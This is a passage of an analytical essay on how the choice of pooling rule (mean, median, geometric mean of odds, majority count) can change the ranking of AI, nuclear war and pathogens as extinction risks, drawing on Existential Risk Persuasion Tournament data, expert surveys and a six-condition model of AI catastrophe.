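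Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, applied the same mathematics to surveys that compare the average happiness of two groups. They show that when one group has the higher mean and the other the higher variance, stretching the scale exponentially by a large enough factor always reverses the order. The published version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), reverses standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations its abstract calls plausible. Bond and Lang object that happiness has an order but no natural unit, so every stretched scale is as good as the original. This objection applies only partly to probabilities, which do have a natural unit, since a 2% risk means twice as many expected deaths as a 1% risk of the same event. Still, it means that anyone who averages log-odds instead of probabilities has to justify the change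 of scale.

The lognormal formula can give a mean above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. With an AI median of 1% and s = 1.5, it gives 389%.

The formula runs into trouble well before the implied mean gets near 100%. With s = 1.5, half of that mean comes from answers at least 150,000 times the median, and those answers would exceed 100% unless the median is below about 0.0007%. If every answer above 100% is counted as 100% and the nuclear median is 0.3%, as in the invented set, the AI median can be only about seven times lower, not 27 times, before AI loses its lead under the mean. The limit approaches 27 only when both medians are tiny. Even then, about one respondent in 3,600 would give the answers that supply half of the mean, and a survey of a hundred people would probably miss them.

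The formula can be far off, as the XPT data show. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, converted all participants' probabilities of extinction between 2023 and 2100 into annual risks and left out the zeros. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th for AI and 5,760 times for nuclear war. If the answers were lognormal, those ratios would correspond to spreads of about 1.7 and 1.1, close to the 1.5 and 1.0 used above. The formula would then put the mean at about 2,800 times the median for AI and 32 times for nuclear war. The actual figures were 9 and 16, so AI had the wider spread but the smaller ratio of mean to median.

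The 100% ceiling explains part of this, but the distribution of the AI answers explains more. Their geometric mean, 0.0055% a year, was less than half their median of 0.0129%, whereas the two are equal in a lognormal distribution. Much of the spread came from people who gave extremely low probabilities, which hardly affect the arithmetic mean. A wide spread raises that mean relative to the median only when it extends upwards, so an analyst can't predict a reversal from the spread alone.

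### Ranking by difference, by ratio and by majority

When the same people answer both questions, the difference between the average answers equals the average of each person's difference. The arithmetic mean therefore ranks AI above nuclear war when the average of each person's AI probability minus her nuclear probability is positive. The geometric mean of odds averages log-odds instead, so it ranks AI higher when the average logarithm of each person's *odds ratio* (the odds she gives AI divided by the odds she gives nuclear war) is positive.

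Suppose that the person most worried about AI is also the most worried about nuclear war, and so on down both lists.

| Person | AI | Nuclear war | Difference (points) | Odds ratio | Log of odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | +19.0 | 25 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | +4.5 | 10 | +1.02 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | −0.2 | 1/3 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.2% | −0.19 | 1/20 | −1.30 |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | −0.10 | 1/1,000 | −3.00 |
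| Average | | | +4.6 | | −0.47 |

The mean depends on the differences between each person's estimates for AI and nuclear war. Person 2's difference alone outweighs those of persons 3, 4 and 5, because no one can reduce AI's lead by more than her own nuclear estimate, and the nuclear estimates are all small. AI would still lead under the mean if either person 1 or person 2 had said 0% for AI, but not if both had. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, and person 5 counts the most because she thinks nuclear war is a thousand times likelier than AI to cause extinction. If she had put AI above about 0.023% instead of at 0.0001%, this rule would have ranked AI first.

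Ranking by ratio has the advantage of ignoring how high a person's numbers are in general. If person 1 had given a tenth of her estimate for both hazards, the geometric mean of odds would still have made AI about a third as likely as nuclear war, but AI's lead under the arithmetic mean would have halved, from twelvefold to sixfold. In *Ranking by rating*, Sprumont (2018) proves a general result of this kind for items scored on several dimensions. A ranking method must use a weighted geometric mean if it is symmetric, monotonic and continuous, if the order of two items doesn't depend on the others, and if the ranking is invariant (roughly, unaffected by a change of units). The theorem matters for hazards only if one thinks people's relative judgements deserve more trust than their absolute levels.

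Another way to use the individual comparisons is to count how many people think each hazard is likelier. In the table, three of the five people think nuclear war is likelier, so the majority gives the same ranking as the median and the geometric mean of odds. But a majority can also disagree with all three rules at once, as another invented group shows.

| Person | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
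| A | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| E | 0.001% | 1.6% |
| Mean | 0.37% | 0.62% |
| Median | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.11% | 0.40% |

Four of the five experts put AI first, but every pooling rule puts nuclear war first. The median does so even though the typical expert rates AI 25% higher than nuclear war, because the two medians come from different people. B gave the median answer for AI, and C gave the median answer for nuclear war.

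*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in tests of language software, where several systems are scored on the same items. The difference between two means equals the mean of the differences, but the same isn't true of medians. In 296 real evaluations, the mean and the median gave different best systems in 18% of cases. A method based on which system wins on each item gave a different result from the mean in 40% of cases and from the median in 41%. Peyrard and colleagues recommend counting wins because, they argue, a better system should do better on most items.

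That argument is weaker for hazards. A majority count gives the same weight to A, who thinks AI slightly likelier, as to E, who thinks nuclear war 1,600 times likelier, and it doesn't measure how large either risk is. With three hazards, a majority may not produce a ranking at all. If three people rank them, from most to least likely, as AI, nuclear war, pandemics; nuclear war, pandemics, AI; and pandemics, AI, nuclear war, then two of the three put AI above nuclear war, two put nuclear war above pandemics, and two put pandemics above AI. Pooled probabilities can't form a cycle like this.

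Counting how many people rate AI as likelier than nuclear war also requires that the same people answered both questions. An analyst who takes AI estimates from one survey and nuclear estimates from another can only calculate how often a randomly chosen AI estimate exceeds a randomly chosen nuclear one. In the group of A to E, that happens in 10 of the 25 possible pairings, so this comparison ranks nuclear war higher even though four of the five people rank AI higher. Medical statisticians call this conflict *Hand's paradox*. It arises in drug trials because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it, and *Causal Interpretation of Regressions With Ranks* (2024) notes that cases where the two comparisons disagree are not hard to find. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), guaranteeing that they agree takes strong assumptions, such as a treatment that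 changes every patient's outcome by the same amount. For hazards, everyone's AI estimate would have to exceed their nuclear estimate by the same number of percentage points, which is unrealistic when AI estimates differ by factors of thousands.

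## What the 2022 tournament data show under different rules

The Forecasting Research Institute has released the XPT's individual answers, so anyone can check whether the pooling rule changes the order of AI and nuclear war. For extinction by 2100, AI ranks above nuclear war under the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, with a probability about 6 to 10 times as high. The rule is more likely to change the order for nearer dates and for catastrophes short of extinction, where nuclear war ranks first by the published medians.

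### Who answered and how the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Hadshar gives these numbers the other way round). The published expert tables draw on about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts, 14 biorisk experts and 15 people who study existential risk in general. The institute found the experts partly by approaching organisations that work on existential risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, warns against treating the biorisk group as representative of its field. According to the tournament report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

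*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT as its main source on biological catastrophe, describes how participants worked in teams. Superforecasters first worked with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The tournament had 59 questions.

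Hardly anyone changed their mind, so the final answers were nearly as spread out as the first ones. Dropouts may have affected the final answers more than persuasion did. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments for extinction this century.

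The two main questions had parallel wording. Forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, as the XPT defines it, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, and how likely "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" were to do so by the same dates. The two events can overlap. Some teams named nuclear weapons as a way AI might kill everyone, and extinction by that route would seem to count under both questions.

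### The published medians

The tournament report gives medians as its main results and justifies that choice in a discussion of aggregation. These are the superforecasters' medians, with 88 people answering each question.

| Event | AI | Nuclear war | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | Nuclear war, 10 times |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | AI, 3 times |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | AI, 5 times |
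| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | Nuclear war, 50 times |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | Nuclear war, 2.5 times |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | Nuclear war, 1.9 times |

AI overtakes nuclear war as the likelier cause of extinction between 2030 and 2050. Nuclear war remains the likelier cause of catastrophe throughout, but its lead over AI shrinks from fiftyfold to less than twofold.

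The specialists' medians are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction as 0.02% by 2030, 0.12% by 2050 and 0.55% by 2100. (Some online sources give figures as high as 3% for 2100, which don't match the institute's table.) The AI experts' medians for AI extinction at the same dates are 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. Using each hazard's own specialists therefore gives a tie in 2030 and a lead for AI afterwards. But this compares the answers of 13 people with those of 29 others, so differences in temperament between the two groups get mixed up with differences between the hazards.

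The median of a group this size can change a lot when a few people are left out. After the tournament, 78 of the 88 superforecasters filled in a further survey. The median of their original tournament forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Leaving out the other ten, most of whom must have been in the upper half, cut the median by about 40%.

Choosing whose forecasts to count can move the median even further. Hadshar reports medians for the 20% of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts. Among superforecasters (16 people), the median for AI extinction by 2100 falls to 0.088%, and among AI experts (5 people) it falls from 3% to 0.24%. AI probably still ranks above nuclear war among these superforecasters. Their 0.088% is close to the 0.074% that all the superforecasters gave for nuclear war, but good predictors gave lower estimates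 for every hazard, so their nuclear median is presumably lower too. The case for giving these people more weight is also weak. Superforecasters did better at this task only because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, had the tournament report evaluated. It later used the language model Claude to compare the report with the 2025 journal article. According to Claude's comparison, the article did not add the further statistical metrics and inference the reviewers wanted. This deserves only light weight because it is a model's reading of two long documents, but comparing pooling rules does require more statistics than the median.

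### One set of answers, three rules

Grilo supplied some of them by re-pooling the answers of all participants, both superforecasters and experts. For extinction by 2100, he had 163 answers on AI and 161 on nuclear war, or 156 and 151 excluding answers of zero. His pooled figures are annual risks for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

| Annual risk of extinction | AI | Nuclear war | AI divided by nuclear war |
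|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.0000090% | 0.13 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 0.0517% | 11 |
| Highest answer | 3.19% | 0.885% | 3.6 |

AI ranks first under all three rules. The curves cross, however, because the 5th-percentile estimate for nuclear war is about seven times the one for AI. Some rule of the kind discussed earlier would therefore put nuclear war first, but it would have to depend almost entirely on the most sceptical respondents, and nobody proposes such a rule.

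The arithmetic mean gives a pooled figure about 22 times higher than the geometric mean of odds for each hazard, so AI's lead is the same under both. This is a coincidence, and it hides the difference in shape described earlier. The AI answers extend further below their median, and the nuclear answers extend further above theirs. Both differences reduce AI's lead from the tenfold lead it has under the median. AI's lead is therefore largest under the median, whereas we would expect it to be largest under the mean if AI ranked first only because a few alarmed people pulled up its average.

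The result doesn't depend on one or two people either. Nuclear war would lead under the arithmetic mean only if at least five of the most worried respondents cut their AI estimates to zero and kept their nuclear ones, because even the highest AI estimate makes up only about a sixth of the AI total. Reversing the ranking under the geometric mean of odds would take about 40 additional respondents who each thought nuclear war a thousand times more likely than AI to cause extinction.

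Karger and colleagues give a reason to be wary of the highest answers. They report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, though not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. They think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. These people's forecasts largely determine the arithmetic mean for 2100. But it seems to me at least as likely that someone who answers one in a trillion is badly calibrated, and such answers have the most influence on the geometric mean of odds.

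Grilo left out the zeros, which slightly favoured nuclear war over AI. Ten people answered zero for nuclear extinction and seven for AI, most of them superforecasters, so dropping them removed more sceptics from the nuclear set. Keeping these people and replacing their zeros with a small number changes the geometric mean of odds as follows.

| Treatment of zeros | AI (annual) | Nuclear war (annual) | AI divided by nuclear war |
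|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |
| Replaced by the 5th percentile of the other answers | 0.0038% | 0.00070% | 5.4 |
| Replaced by one in 100 billion for the whole period | 0.0023% | 0.00030% | 7.7 |

Hickman and Jacobs's software uses the 5th percentile by default. The pooled figures vary up to threefold depending on the treatment, but the ranking stays the same.

### From annual risks to totals by 2100

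In August 2025, after a reader told him that annual risks are hard to picture, Grilo added statistics on the total risk to the spreadsheet behind his post. Most of the annual figures convert easily to totals. The medians become 1.0% for AI and 0.10% for nuclear war, and the geometric means of odds become about 0.4% and 0.07%. The highest answers were 92% for AI and 50% for nuclear war.

Compounding the arithmetic mean of the annual risks overstates the mean total risk, but we can still bound that total. Each person's total is at most 78 times their annual risk, and the multiple shrinks as the risk grows because no total can exceed 100%. The multiple is about 29 for the highest AI answer and about 57 for the highest nuclear answer. The mean total for AI is therefore between 29 and 78 times its mean annual risk of 0.120%, or 3.5% to 9.4%. For nuclear war it is between 1.2% and 1.6%. AI's mean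 total is at least twice as high, so converting to annual risks did not create its lead.

### How much of the total risk is AI

The pooling rule affects AI's share of all extinction risk more than its rank. Participants also estimated the chance of extinction from any cause, and Grilo pooled those answers the same way.

| Rule | Extinction from any cause (annual) | AI as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
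| Arithmetic mean | 0.165% | 73% |
| Median | 0.0287% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0136% | 40% |

Grilo calls the 40% figure somewhat intriguing, but it probably arises because means add up, while medians and geometric means don't. If each participant's estimates for the separate hazards sum to their estimate for the total, then the mean estimates for the hazards sum to the mean total, apart from small effects of converting to annual risks. The means for AI, nuclear war and non-anthropogenic causes such as asteroids and volcanoes add up to about 90% of the mean for all causes, which leaves a plausible remainder for pathogens. The medians for the same three add up to only half of the median total, and the geometric means to slightly less than half of theirs.

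The superforecasters' published medians have the same gap. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-anthropogenic causes add up to 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. Someone dividing a budget in proportion to risk would get quite different answers from the mean and the median, even though both rank AI first.

The non-anthropogenic estimates are also the best example in these data of a single answer dominating a mean. Nuclear war is about 20 times as likely as non-anthropogenic hazards to cause extinction under the median and the geometric mean of odds, but only 2.5 times as likely under the arithmetic mean. One participant put non-anthropogenic extinction by 2100 at 50%, and that answer accounts for about 70% of the mean of 150 answers. The highest nuclear answer was also 50%, perhaps from the same person, but it accounts for only 28% of the nuclear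 mean. The long geological record of asteroids and volcanoes makes 50% indefensible, so the median is clearly the better summary here. The high answers on AI are harder to dismiss because AI has no such record.

### Where the order probably does depend on the rule

Extinction by 2030 is the question on which the pooling rule is most likely to change the ranking. The superforecasters' median is ten times higher for nuclear war than for AI. In the first stage, however, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. Even if the other 87 had all answered zero, the mean would have been 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the final median for AI.

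For nuclear war to still rank first under the mean, its mean would have to exceed 0.25%, or 250 times its median. In Grilo's data for 2100, the nuclear mean was 16 times the median. The multiple could well be larger for 2030, because extinction estimates for nearer dates are more spread out, but 250 seems unlikely. So in the first stage the mean very probably put AI first while the median put nuclear war first, and one person's estimate was enough to cause this reversal. Whether it lasted to the final stage depends on whether that person kept an answer of that size.

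The top-ranked risk is less clear for catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate is 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI. AI would rank first under the mean if its ratio of mean to median were about 1.9 times that of nuclear war. If the answers were lognormal and those for nuclear war had a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, those for AI would need a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

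The institute reports less disagreement about nuclear risk than about AI risk, so AI could plausibly overtake nuclear war if the mean replaced the median. But the AI answers on extinction were also more spread out than the nuclear ones, and using the mean there raised the nuclear estimate more. If the catastrophe answers are distributed the same way, switching to the mean would increase nuclear war's lead. Settling this requires the individual answers rather than the medians.

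Estimates of nuclear catastrophe are probably less skewed than estimates of nuclear extinction, which would make it easier for AI to rank first for catastrophe under the mean. The nuclear experts' median for extinction by 2100 is seven times the superforecasters', but their median for catastrophe is only twice as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups differ more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear war. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The chance of extinction depends heavily on how severe nuclear winter would be, so a few people who expect a severe one could raise the mean for extinction far above the median. The chance of catastrophe depends on it less, since a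 large enough war could kill a tenth of humanity more directly.

The institute found that people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. The same worried minority therefore largely determines the mean for both AI and nuclear war, so the mean ranks the hazards roughly as that minority does.

### Pathogens

Pathogens are harder to rank because the institute left questions about them out of the main tournament. Participants answered those questions in surveys before and after it. The published medians come from the second survey, which Williams says 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed.

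| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction, engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction, natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimated probability of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude, while the biorisk experts' median rose slightly. Fourteen of these experts answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second. The median of seven answers is one person's answer, so the rise may reflect only which experts were left.

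To get one figure for pathogens, the institute adds the medians for engineered and natural ones, which gives the superforecasters 1.8% for catastrophe, just below their 2.13% for AI. The sum of two medians can be far from the median of people's own totals. Suppose three people put engineered pathogens at 0.1%, 0.8% and 5%, and natural pathogens at 4%, 1% and 0.2%, respectively. The medians are 0.8% and 1%, which add up to 1.8%, but the three people's totals are 4.1%, 1.8% and 5.2%, with a median of 4.1%. Adding medians is exact if people rank in the same order on both questions, and the correlation between their answers suggests that the real error is smaller than in this example. Still, if the true median were a fifth higher than 1.8%, pathogens would be level with AI.

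Williams writes that every group in the XPT, including the specialists, considered pathogens the least likely of the three hazards to cause a catastrophe or extinction. That is difficult to reconcile with the specialists' median estimates for extinction, which are 3% for AI, 1.01% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. The superforecasters did rank pathogens last for extinction, at 0.012%.

Engineered pathogens could overtake nuclear war under the mean. The biorisk experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens is 100 times the superforecasters', the widest gap between the two groups on any of these pathogen questions. With a gap that wide, a minority of high answers would usually dominate an average. Grilo's analysis covers only questions from the main tournament, so it can't show whether the order would change. The main tournament included a question about a pathogen killing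 more than 1% of humanity within five years, but no matching question for AI or nuclear war.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Participants last changed their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their AI estimates are much more out of date than their nuclear war estimates. Autumn 2022 was also an unusual time to forecast nuclear war. Some teams argued that the war in Ukraine had made the period exceptionally dangerous, and others replied that this was recency bias.

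The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions that had resolved and found that participants had underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is more dangerous, but many participants' estimates depended on when advanced AI would arrive. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, more than four times the 0.225% that the same people had given for AI extinction without that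 assumption. The AI experts' median went from 2% to 6%. (The conditional question asked about extinction from any cause, so part of each increase may have nothing to do with AI.)

If everyone's odds on AI rose by the same factor, the median and the geometric mean of odds would rise by about that factor while these pooled estimates are small. The arithmetic mean would rise by less, because people who already say 50% or 90% have little room to go higher. AI's lead for extinction by 2100 would grow under every rule, and doubling the superforecasters' odds on AI would bring it level with nuclear war in their median for catastrophe.

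## Other published comparisons, and what happens when hazards are pooled by different rules

Few sources besides the XPT can be used to test whether the pooling rule changes a ranking. Surveys that cover several hazards tend to publish only medians, and surveys that also publish a mean tend to cover only AI. Analysts therefore often assemble rankings from different sources, and such rankings are easier to overturn than any in the XPT.

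### Sources that cover several hazards

Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at the 2008 conference in Oxford about eight hazards at three levels of severity, all before 2100. These are the medians for four of the hazards.

| Deaths by 2100 | AI | Nuclear wars | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 10% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| At least 1 billion | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
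| Human extinction | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% |

AI ranks last of the four for a million deaths and first for extinction. The median for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that participants mostly thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The ranking also depends on how hazards are grouped. The survey had a separate question about all wars, and its median for extinction was 4%, which is close to the median for AI and well above the median for nuclear war.

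The report shows individual answers only as scattered dots on a chart and doesn't give the number of respondents, so a mean can only be estimated from it by eye. Engineered pandemics would overtake AI under the mean only if their ratio of mean to median were more than 2.5 times AI's, and nuclear war only if its ratio were more than five times AI's. In the XPT data on extinction, nuclear war's ratio was about 1.8 times AI's, so AI would probably still rank above nuclear war under the mean, but its lead over pandemics is less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although they note that some may have meant zero. If more people meant zero by a blank on the AI question than on the others, AI's median is too high relative to the other risks' medians.

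Metaculus's question about human extinction by 2100, with its median of 1% and mean of 8%, doesn't separate the hazards. The site also didn't accept forecasts below 1% at the time, so neither the median nor a geometric mean of odds could have been lower, however sceptical the forecasters were.

Metaculus has also asked what the cause would be if a catastrophe happened. Pooling the answers to this conditional question can rank the hazards differently from pooling their unconditional probabilities. Suppose two people answer as follows.

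| | Chance of a catastrophe | Share due to AI | Share due to nuclear war | Resulting risk from AI | Resulting risk from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 20% | 80% | 10% | 16% | 2% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 11% | 42.5% | 50% | 8.05% | 1.9% |

Averaging the shares puts nuclear war first, while averaging the resulting risks puts AI first by a factor of four. The first method gives the sceptic's view of the cause equal weight, even though she thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely. The geometric mean of odds puts nuclear war first whether it is applied to the shares or the risks. On a site where anyone can answer any question, the people who forecast the cause may not be the people who forecast the catastrophe, so we can't tell from the community's figures for each question which order is right.

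A third kind of source is a collection of other people's estimates, such as Aird's database. Aird converted eight estimates of total risk to a one-century period and found a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. The geometric mean of odds for the same eight is about 11%. The database also has enough estimates of single hazards for a rough comparison of engineered pandemics with nuclear war. Three of its sources estimated both risks: Ord, the Oxford conference, and a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong. Fodor estimated only the pandemic risk.

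| | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Oxford conference (median) | 2% | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| Fodor | 0.0002% | no estimate |
| *Arithmetic mean, first three* | 1.8% | 0.37% |
| *Median, first three* | 2% | 0.1% |
| *Geometric mean of odds, first three* | 0.089% | 0.080% |
| *Geometric mean of odds, all four* | 0.019% | 0.080% |

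With the first three sources, pandemics rank first under every pooling rule, but their lead is twentyfold under the median and almost nothing under the geometric mean of odds. Adding Fodor's estimate reverses the order under the geometric mean of odds, but pandemics still rank first under the mean (1.3%) and the median (1.0%).

These published numbers do show a rank reversal, but it is a poor example. The three sources define the event differently: the conference asked about extinction, Ord about existential catastrophe, and Pamlin and Armstrong about extinction or a collapse without recovery. The reversal also depends on including Fodor, a sceptic who estimated the risk from AI but not from nuclear war. His AI estimate, 0.05%, was far below Ord's, so he would presumably have given a low figure for nuclear war too. Ord, the conference and Fodor all put AI above engineered pandemics, so none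 of the usual pooling rules could reverse that order when combining their estimates.

### Surveys about AI alone

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. In the 2023 edition, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability, with no end year, that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is 3.2 times the median. Two papers published in 2026 still use this edition as their point of comparison.

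The 2022 edition shows a weakness of the median that is unrelated to extreme answers. Grace (2022) reports a median of 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction because humans fail to control AI, though the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. Grace suggests this may just be because different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median often lands on one of them, and adding or removing a few respondents can double it. The same instability could affect a comparison between two hazards whose medians differ by a factor of two, as the XPT superforecasters' medians for nuclear and AI catastrophe nearly do.

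The gap between mean and median depends on who is asked as well as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, so the two rules gave similar results. The audience had chosen to attend and answered in bands rather than exact numbers, so its level of worry is weak evidence of anyone else's. But answers centred on 50% can spread in both directions, while answers centred on 1% can spread far only upward, which pulls the mean above the median.

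Language models give an even narrower spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected probabilities from 241 models, with a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a factor of 4.5, so the mean and the geometric mean of odds would both be close to the median. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on much the same text and their estimates are hardly independent.

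Expert panels that look at AI more closely don't help rank it against nuclear war or pandemics either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see summaries of each other's answers. Its 272 experts compared 24 kinds of AI risk only with one another. When asked which three worried them most for 2025 to 2030, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. The top figure is only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if the choices had been spread evenly. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th by this count but 20th by rated severity, partly because the question was different and partly because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

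| Source | Question and horizon | Respondents | Published figures | Tests the ranking of hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Deaths from eight hazards by 2100 | Conference participants, number not given | Medians and charts | No, only one rule |
| Metaculus, July 2019 | No living humans on 1 January 2100 | Anyone who registers | Median and mean | No, all causes together |
| Aird | Various hazards, mostly over about a century | Authors and surveys | Single figures | Roughly, with mixed definitions |
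| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no end year | 1,321 researchers | Median and mean | No, AI only |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 24 AI risks, 2025–2030 | 272 experts | Shares and ratings | No, AI only |

### A chain of six conditions

The clearest published case of two pooling rules giving very different figures for AI is *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, which invited arguments against its own estimates of AI risk. The essay uses the model from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks an AI catastrophe into six conditions that must all hold. Multiplying the probability of each condition, given the ones before it, gives the probability of the catastrophe.

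Bates asked 42 readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common topic to answer the six questions. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts. The questions were conditional on somebody building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had no end year. They also excluded catastrophes caused by people deliberately giving an AI a destructive task.

| Condition, given the ones above it | Pooled answer (geometric mean of odds) |
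|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
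| **Product** | **18.7%** |

Multiplying pooled answers ignores how much people disagreed about each one. To include the disagreement, Bates borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. A computer separately draws one respondent's answer at random for each of the six conditions and multiplies the six answers. It does this 5,000 times, and the results represent the range of views in the community. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean was about 9.7%.

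The two figures differ sixfold because a low answer can shrink a product by a much larger factor than a high answer can raise it. If the typical answer is 60%, a single draw of 10% cuts the result to a sixth, while a draw of 100%, the highest possible, raises it by only two thirds. The results therefore have a long tail of very low values, which pulls down the geometric mean but hardly moves the arithmetic mean.

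The sixfold gap builds up across the six conditions. Because the computer draws each answer independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the six means, so a final mean of 9.7% corresponds to an average answer of about 68% per condition (0.68 to the sixth power is about 0.1). The geometric mean of the products is also the product of the six geometric means, and 1.6% corresponds to about 50% per condition. The two averages differ by a factor of only about 1.35 at each condition, but 1.35 to the sixth power is about 6. With twelve conditions of the same kind, the gap would be a factor of about 36.

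The order of the steps matters even more than the rule. The 18.7% in the table and the 1.6% from the simulation were both calculated from the same answers using geometric means of odds, but the answers were pooled before multiplying for the first figure and after multiplying for the second. When most answers to a question are above 50%, the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than the arithmetic mean. For answers of 98% and 20%, for example, it is 78%, against an arithmetic mean of 59%. Pooling the answers for each condition first therefore gives a high figure, whereas multiplying first leaves most of the results well below 50%, where the same rule gives a low one.

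The simulation also combines answers from different people. Suppose one person answers 90% to all six questions and another answers 30% to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If the simulation draws each answer at random from either person, the mean falls to 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7%, because most simulated chains include some low answers. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 2.0% either way. Real respondents are less consistent than these two, but the effect shows up in the survey.

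| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall probability directly, pool by geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Pool each condition by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
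| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Part of the difference comes from missing answers.

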